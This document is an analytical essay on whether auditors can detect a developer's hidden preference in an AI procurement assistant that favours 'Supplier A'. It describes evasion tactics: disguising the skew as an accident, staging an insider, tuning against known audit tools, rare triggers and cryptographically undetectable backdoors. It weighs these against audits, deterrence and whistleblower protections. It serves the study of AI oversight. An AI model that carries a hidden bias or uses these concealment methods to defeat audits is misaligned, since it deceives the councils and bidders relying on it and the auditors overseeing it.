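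A high standard of proof seems right for a public accusation, because a false accusation could ruin an honest company, and investigators have confidently accused innocent models in auditing games. But auditors don't need to prove intent to warn people about a skew. They can publish its size straight away, say that its cause is unknown, and list the records they have asked the developer for.

If the developer refuses to hand over the records, that is also evidence of a deliberate policy, but it is weak because honest companies guard their training methods too. Suppose a developer with a policy to hide would refuse 70% of the time and any other developer 40% of the time. A refusal would then raise the probability that the skew was policy from 40% to about 54%. That is enough for a council to choose another product, but not enough to accuse the developer of fraud.

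### A plausible accident as insurance

A developer that expects to be caught has good reason to make the skew look like an accident. Experiments have shown that ordinary training can produce conditional behaviour that nobody intended, which makes that explanation plausible.

The developer could, for instance, make the assistant favor two of Supplier A's eight rivals as well, so that it seems to prefer large, established firms in general. If that pattern has a likelihood of 0.3 under accident and 0.1 under each of the other explanations, the original priors give a 92% probability of accident and only 4% of policy. Supplier A would share some of its advantage, but the developer would be nearly safe from accusation.

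A company can similarly shift blame to an employee by arranging for the change to happen outside the normal process. In the earlier example, discovering that one engineer had skipped the review reduced the probability of policy to 12%. That calculation assumed that such a discovery is rare when the skew is policy. If staging raises its likelihood under policy from 0.05 to 0.3, the same discovery leaves policy and insider at 45% each. Auditors should therefore treat a bypassed review as strong evidence against the company's involvement only if the company couldn't easily have staged it.

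A plausible claim that a skew was accidental protects a developer less the second time. After a real accident, an honest company can be expected to add a test to catch the same problem. If the buying assistant favours Supplier A again a year later, the company has to explain why the test missed it or why there wasn't one.

### Records that remove the excuse

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise every release, and that someone independent check that the released model matches the approved version. Logs should record who approved the model, what tests it went through and how the developer intended it to behave. They also want several people to authorise any change to the training data, and they want a record of every filter and modification that staff apply to it. Their main concern is tampering that the developer doesn't want, but the same records would make it harder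 for a developer to hide its own tampering.

Suppose the developer's log for the buying assistant records that it should have no preference between suppliers, along with the results of any name-swap test run before release. If a test revealed the three-point skew, the developer knew about it. If a large and well-designed test found no skew, a later accident or unauthorised change becomes more credible. If there was no test, the developer was careless at best. Without the log, the developer could choose whichever of these explanations suited it once the skew became public.

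The records are convincing only if the developer can't rewrite them afterwards. The developer could send a hash of each day's log to an outside organisation, which would not learn the contents but could later confirm that nobody had altered the log. Prompts are the easiest place to start because a complete history of a system prompt takes up almost no space. Training is much harder to document. Banerjee and Aarne note that saving the model at every training step would take enormous amounts of storage, that auditors may be unable to reproduce a training run exactly, and that many security measures slow staff enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

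Executives who can override controls may also be able to keep an instruction out of the log, but somebody usually has to carry it out, and that person can testify. Auditors could separately interview the engineers behind each relevant change, starting with changes that have no reason logged. They could ask what the change was for and who requested it, then compare the answers with the log. Interviews work much better if the law or a contract protects employees who speak up.

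### When the cause shouldn't matter

A bidder that lost a contract because of the skew suffered the same loss whether a director or bad data caused it. It therefore seems reasonable to separate remedies from punishment. Whatever the cause, the developer should have to correct the skew, tell every council that used the assistant and help them review the affected contracts. Fines and bans from future tenders should depend on what the developer knew or intended.

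The case for holding the developer responsible whatever the cause is strongest when the developer promised neutrality, when it could easily have found the skew and when the councils could not. All three conditions hold for the buying assistant. The developer said the assistant weighed only price, quality and delivery, and software could have run the roughly 2,200 comparisons needed to catch a three-point skew. The US General Services Administration's contract clause already follows this approach in part by making contractors responsible even for models they don't control.

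This case is nearly as strong when an insider caused the skew, because the developer chose the employee, granted the access and designed the review. The employee may also be hard to prosecute. Banerjee and Aarne write that US economic espionage law clearly applies if a foreign government is involved, but that other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which to their knowledge no court has applied to employees who corrupted a model through legitimate access. If the developer could escape responsibility by blaming an employee, the councils might have no recourse.

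An outsider's attack is the hardest case because no filter catches every poisoned example, and a small developer that took sensible precautions could go bankrupt paying for somebody else's sabotage. One option is to limit the developer's liability until it learns of the skew, or should have learned of it, and to hold it fully liable for any harm after that. The same rule would cover a developer that unknowingly inherits a skew by building on another company's model.

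Any such rule needs a minimum skew size, because an auditor who tests 50 suppliers precisely enough will find small differences in every assistant. It also has to apply to developers that never tested for a skew. Otherwise a developer's safest course would be not to test.

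## Whether the evader or the auditor has the advantage

A developer that wants to favour Supplier A secretly and a council worried about this both have to judge whether the developer could get away with it. Nobody can work this out by counting past cases, because successful concealment goes undetected. But the arguments for each side are fairly easy to check one at a time, and a lot depends on details such as who holds the weights and who can still change them.

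### What favours the evader

A developer can add a preference to a system prompt in a minute, while an auditor can send 100,000 prompts and find nothing. But most of the developer's work is making the preference activate when Supplier A needs it, stay out of other conversations and survive the next update. The developer can check this only by running something like an audit of its own. Careful concealment is also harder to train than a fixed trigger phrase, as Lamerton and Roger found with their narrow loyalty. Planting a preference is clearly easier than finding one when the tuning is crude, but crude tuning is also the easiest for auditors to find.

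The evader also knows the auditors' published tools. It can run Petri or Microsoft's scanner on ten versions of the assistant and release one that passes. Auditors could keep their methods secret, but then other researchers couldn't check them. A better answer is for the auditors or some outside organisation to keep a copy of the weights. Auditors can then choose their prompts after the developer has finished training, and repeat the audit years later with tools that didn't exist when the developer planted the preference. If auditors can only reach the model through an API, the developer can replace it whenever a new tool appears. Beating a known tool may also weaken the preference, as it did in Haselhorst and colleagues' experiment.

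There are also far too many possible triggers to test them all. But Supplier A gains nothing from a trigger that never appears in a real tender. Either tenders contain it naturally, so a large enough sample of real ones will include it, or somebody adds it on purpose, most likely in Supplier A's own bids. Councils usually keep old bids, so auditors could have someone reword Supplier A's without changing the price or terms, then check whether the originals win noticeably more often. Their usual name swap would miss this kind of trigger, because the phrase would stay in the text and help whichever company was named. Rewording bids won't help if the trigger is in the conversation, as with rushed buyers.

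### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The last argument that the evader has the advantage is mathematical. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount. The bank tests the classifier's accuracy and finds nothing wrong, because applications with exactly those digits almost never occur by chance.

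In their definition, a backdoor consists of an altered model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input very slightly so that the altered model reverses its decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

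Goldwasser and colleagues' results depend on the auditor's access. For black-box access, they show that a builder can put such a backdoor into any classifier. The method uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key prove that a message is genuine. An auditor without the key has no practical way to find an input on which the original and altered models differ, even by querying both. Seeing some triggered inputs wouldn't help the auditor make new ones, and the backdoor can survive further training.

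For white-box access, where the auditor may see the weights and the training data, they prove undetectability only for two fairly simple kinds of model. One learns from random Fourier features, which are random transformations of the input, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer. The builder runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses.

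All of these proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. Nobody has proved that, but much of modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions. None of the white-box proofs covers a large language model. The black-box result is more relevant here, because an assistant that chooses between two bids is acting as a classifier. It suggests that auditors who can only send prompts could not rule out every backdoor in the buying assistant, however many prompts they sent.

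Still, an undetectable backdoor would be an awkward way to favour Supplier A. Goldwasser and colleagues note that triggered inputs have to be extremely rare in ordinary data, or someone would notice the altered model behaving differently. The backdoor therefore can't shift scores in ordinary tenders by three points. Somebody would have to prepare each of Supplier A's bids with the key, which makes Supplier A a knowing accomplice and adds people who could reveal the scheme.

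A council can also disrupt a backdoor it can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input before the model reads it. For the buying assistant, the council might round the prices and have its own software reword the bids. The defence works only if the noise is larger than the changes that trigger the backdoor, and an evader who knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it.

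Auditors could also supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the developer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues think this could work when a client hires a company only for its computing power and both agree on the training method. They leave open the harder case, where the client is also paying for expertise. The council is in that position, because the buying assistant's developer chose its own data and methods.

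### Why ordinary training can't hide a trigger this well

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on backdoors that enter a model through poisoned training data. Suppose S is a set of examples labelled as triggered or not, Train(S) is the model that results from training on S, and B reads off whether the backdoor fires on an input x. Auditors with a similar set of examples can run the same training and use

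$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

as their own detector of the trigger. It works as well as the backdoor does, because it is a copy of the backdoor. If a model can learn the trigger condition from examples, auditors can learn it from the same number of examples. If the condition is too hard to learn, the developer can't install it this way either.

Kaneko tested triggers that depended on a secret key in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together with an easy key, but both stayed at chance when the key was chosen to make the problem cryptographically hard.

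Kaneko's result is of limited help to a council because auditors need the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the developer used, and they usually struggle to find even one. The proof also excludes a developer that sets weights directly or picks the random numbers for training, and the buying assistant's developer could do both. The result is probably more useful to an honest developer worried about poisoned data. It could also help after a first discovery. If complaints from losing bidders produced a few hundred suspicious tenders, auditors could try to reconstruct the trigger and find the other contracts it affected.

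### What favours the auditor

A hidden preference earns nothing until it changes real decisions, and each changed decision is a chance for someone to notice. Suppose the developer's total gain G comes in equal parts of size g, and each time the preference acts there is a probability q that somebody notices. If these chances are independent, the preference comes to light with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^{G/g}.$$

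If a developer gains £9 million by making £30,000 from each of 300 contracts, and q is 1%, the chance of discovery is about 95%. This is a strong argument that the auditors have the advantage, as long as the gain has to come in small pieces.

The argument fails if the developer can make the whole £9 million from one contract, where the chance of discovery is only 1%. Large contracts attract more scrutiny, since the losing bidders have lawyers and a reason to complain. But even if the chance of discovery is 20% for the large contract, the developer is much safer than with 300 small ones.

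For a single big decision, auditors should test the decision itself. Before the council signs, it could run the actual tender through the assistant again with the bidders' names swapped and the bids reworded. A neutral assistant should choose the better bid whichever name is on it. Auditors don't have to find the trigger by chance, because any trigger in the tender documents is already in the test. However, the assistant might still recognise the repeat as a test, and some decisions can't be tested in advance. An assistant that negotiates live has only one conversation, and a model that helps to train its successor may need to pass on its preference only once.

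Concealment also requires people, any of whom could reveal it. If k people know about the tuning, and each has a probability s of revealing it in any year, the chance that it is still secret after t years is (1 − s)^{kt}. With ten people, a 2% chance each and three years, the chance that somebody has talked is about 45%. With three people, it is about 17%. A developer can probably keep the group that small, since one engineer can fine-tune a model, and the group may shrink further as companies leave more of this work to AI. The people involved also tend to leave records, though only auditors with process access are likely to see them.

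Finally, auditors can keep testing the assistant for as long as it stays on the market, and they need to detect the preference only once. But the harm accumulates until they do, and a developer can remove the preference in an update before the next round of tests. Nobody can then prove that it existed unless somebody kept the old weights or enough of the old replies.

### When evasion pays

A discovery can cost a developer far more than it gained. Suppose it gains B if nobody catches it, and loses F (and gains nothing) if somebody does. With a probability of detection p, evasion pays on average if

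$$(1 - p)B - pF > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p < \frac{B}{B + F}.$$

If B is 100 and F is 900, evasion is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below 10%. Auditors could therefore deter a developer with methods that usually fail to detect evasion, which is encouraging because investigators often missed planted values in auditing games.

The threshold is sensitive to what happens after a discovery, however. In the table, each row changes one or two things in the example.

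| Change to the example | Evasion pays below |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Auditors also bring the full loss F on 10% of honest developers | 19% |
| Only 40% of discoveries lead to the loss, because the developer can often blame an accident | 22% |
| The loss comes ten years late, discounted at 10% a year | 22% |
| The loss comes ten years late and follows only 40% of discoveries | 42% |
| The gain is 10,000 instead of 100 | 92% |

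False accusations weaken deterrence because a developer that may be punished anyway has less to gain from staying honest. The last row is the most troubling because a company can't lose more than it owns, while the gain from steering an election or a government might have no such limit. A state that controls a developer may not care about fines. The model also assumes that a company acts as one person, but an executive who expects to leave in two years may ignore a loss that the company would take in five years.

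The size of F in practice is unclear, because no developer is known to have paid a large penalty for hidden value tuning. A related case may give some idea. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general described July's attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit is about unsafe agents, not secret favouritism, and was filed after the incidents had become public.

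Several audits are better than one if they fail for different reasons. If five independent audits each have a 20% chance of catching a hidden preference, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Suppose instead that all five use the same method, which works on only a quarter of hidden preferences and catches those 80% of the time. Each audit still has a 20% chance, but the five together have only a 25% chance. If the penalty is late and uncertain, as in the 42% row, only the independent audits would deter the developer. A regulator that requires several audits should therefore ask how much their prompts and tools differ, and give at least one team a different kind of access.

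### What exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's cars passed their official emissions tests for years. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments and found that two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its new diesel models. The affair has cost it more than €30 billion.

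The cars were exposed by a test that Volkswagen's software wasn't designed to detect, which supports unannounced tests on real tenders. The case also gives some support to deterrence, since the company's loss was enormous, although the prospect of it evidently didn't deter Volkswagen. It gives less support to relying on insiders to expose evasion, because engineers and managers knew about the software for years, but outsiders' measurements started the investigation.

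Auditors of language models have a harder job than the researchers who road-tested Volkswagen's diesel cars. Exhaust emissions have a legal limit and can be measured on any road, but no comparable standard or instrument exists for a model's advice on taxation. Volkswagen's software also kept emissions high through most ordinary driving, so a few trips were enough to reveal the problem. A few tests of a model would probably miss a preference that affects one tender in a thousand. Volkswagen also could not quietly replace the software overnight, because the cars belonged to their owners, whereas a developer can do so with a model on its own servers.

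### Who pays the auditors

An auditor who is good at finding hidden values may not want to find them if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares proposals for a market of government-licensed AI auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The agencies were also government-certified, but this didn't prevent lax ratings. A strict agency would have lost business at once, while the penalties for lax ratings came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival.

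Developers can undo the benefit of having several auditors by choosing which reports to publish. Suppose the buying assistant's developer can hire three independent auditors, each with an 80% chance of finding the preference, and publish only the most favorable report. The chance that all three find the preference is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the developer gets a clean report almost half the time. Requiring developers to announce every audit before it starts would make this much harder.

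Another remedy is to assign auditors at random. Scholl points out that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors better at their work. A regulator could perhaps keep some of that competition by testing auditors on models with planted preferences and giving more assignments to those who find more of the preferences.

Scholl also doubts that customers will always demand strict audits, because buyers and AI companies don't bear all of the risk. Councils have more reason than most customers to want strict audits, since they overpay when the assistant is biased. But rival bidders bear some of the loss, and they have no say in which auditor the developer hires.

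The comparison has limits, because many of the organisations that now test models are nonprofits, and some refuse payment. Transluce accepts no fee for its assessment at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. But an auditor can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the project. For example, it offered the companies a "silent exit option". Such dependence may be hard to avoid as long as developers can refuse access.

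### Who decides what they publish

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR disclosed this at the top of its post. Readers can therefore discount the findings a little, but they can't tell whether anything was left out.

The terms of the embedded assessments at OpenAI are somewhat better. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It may publicly say if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it requested and the requests OpenAI declined. Apollo Research also has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its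 work.

These rights matter a lot for undisclosed value tuning, because the best evidence of it may be the training data, which a developer can reasonably call intellectual property. Even if an auditor could report only that "restrictions affected our conclusions", that would still warn the council. Transluce will also give its full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This protects well against an employee or executive who acts without the board's knowledge, but poorly if the board approved the tuning.

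An opinion piece in Financial Express suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide which details are too dangerous to publish. The auditor's conclusion, the reasons for any redaction and any serious disagreement would still go on record. This seems easy to accept for the buying assistant, since telling the public that it favours Supplier A poses no obvious danger.

### Whether staff can speak

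Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information.

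The three report different explanations from the company. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he heard he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing company secrets. Wang says the reason given was that she had opened an executive's email. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, she says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and hadn't removed that access when she asked, and that she reported the mistake within minutes.

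According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI was investigating a leak about its model designs when it found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt. METR had contracted Greenblatt, an outside researcher, to help with its own investigation. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

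In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers it fired had described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also says it agrees with them about keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not explain its reasons in more detail.

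Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the evidence. But Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would also deny it. The denial therefore does little to reassure employees who are deciding whether to speak. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If that is true, auditors lose witnesses whether or not the dismissals were fair. In the earlier example, if each person's yearly chance of talking falls from 2% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of ten insiders talks within three years falls from 45% to 14%.

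The current arrangements don't protect witnesses well. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's embedded assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an engineer who had seen training data meant to give a model a secret preference would probably not want the company to know about the conversation before it started.

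US law offers little help to an engineer who reports hidden favouritism. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and hidden favouritism isn't always illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

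A bill to protect AI whistleblowers was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would cover employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal AI law or a company's failure to respond to specific dangers. An engineer who reported a secret preference for Supplier A might well not be covered, because a biased recommendation is not an obvious danger to public safety. Councils could partly make up for this by requiring in the contract that the developer let its staff speak to auditors in confidence.

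### Who is favoured at each level of access

The following judgements are inferences from the arguments and experiments, not measured results.

When auditors have only black-box access, the evader has the advantage unless the auditors already know roughly what to look for. They can easily find a consistent preference for a bidder on their list, but would struggle to find one that appears only after a rare trigger, even with more prompts of the same kind. Unannounced tests on the council's own tenders considerably reduce the evader's advantage for preferences that affect many ordinary contracts.

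The two sides are more evenly matched when the auditor also has white-box access. The auditor probably has the advantage if the developer used ordinary training to link a fixed phrase to a blatant response. The evader probably still has the advantage if the preference is slight, if recognising the condition takes judgement, or if the developer wrote the trigger into the weights by a less ordinary method. White-box access also helps little if councils receive a different model from the one audited.

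Process access helps auditors most, but only if the developer doesn't choose what they see. Otherwise, the developer keeps most of its advantage. Auditors probably have the advantage if they can question staff in confidence and confirm that they have all the training data, because the developer then has to deceive its own employees or rely on their silence.

An auditor should usually beat a developer that needs the model to act on the preference hundreds of times, if the auditor has all three kinds of access, proof that councils receive the audited system, and the right to keep testing after release. The auditor doesn't have that advantage when the preference only needs to affect a single decision that nobody can test in advance. For such a decision, a council would do better to get independent advice from people or from another developer's model than to commission one more audit.
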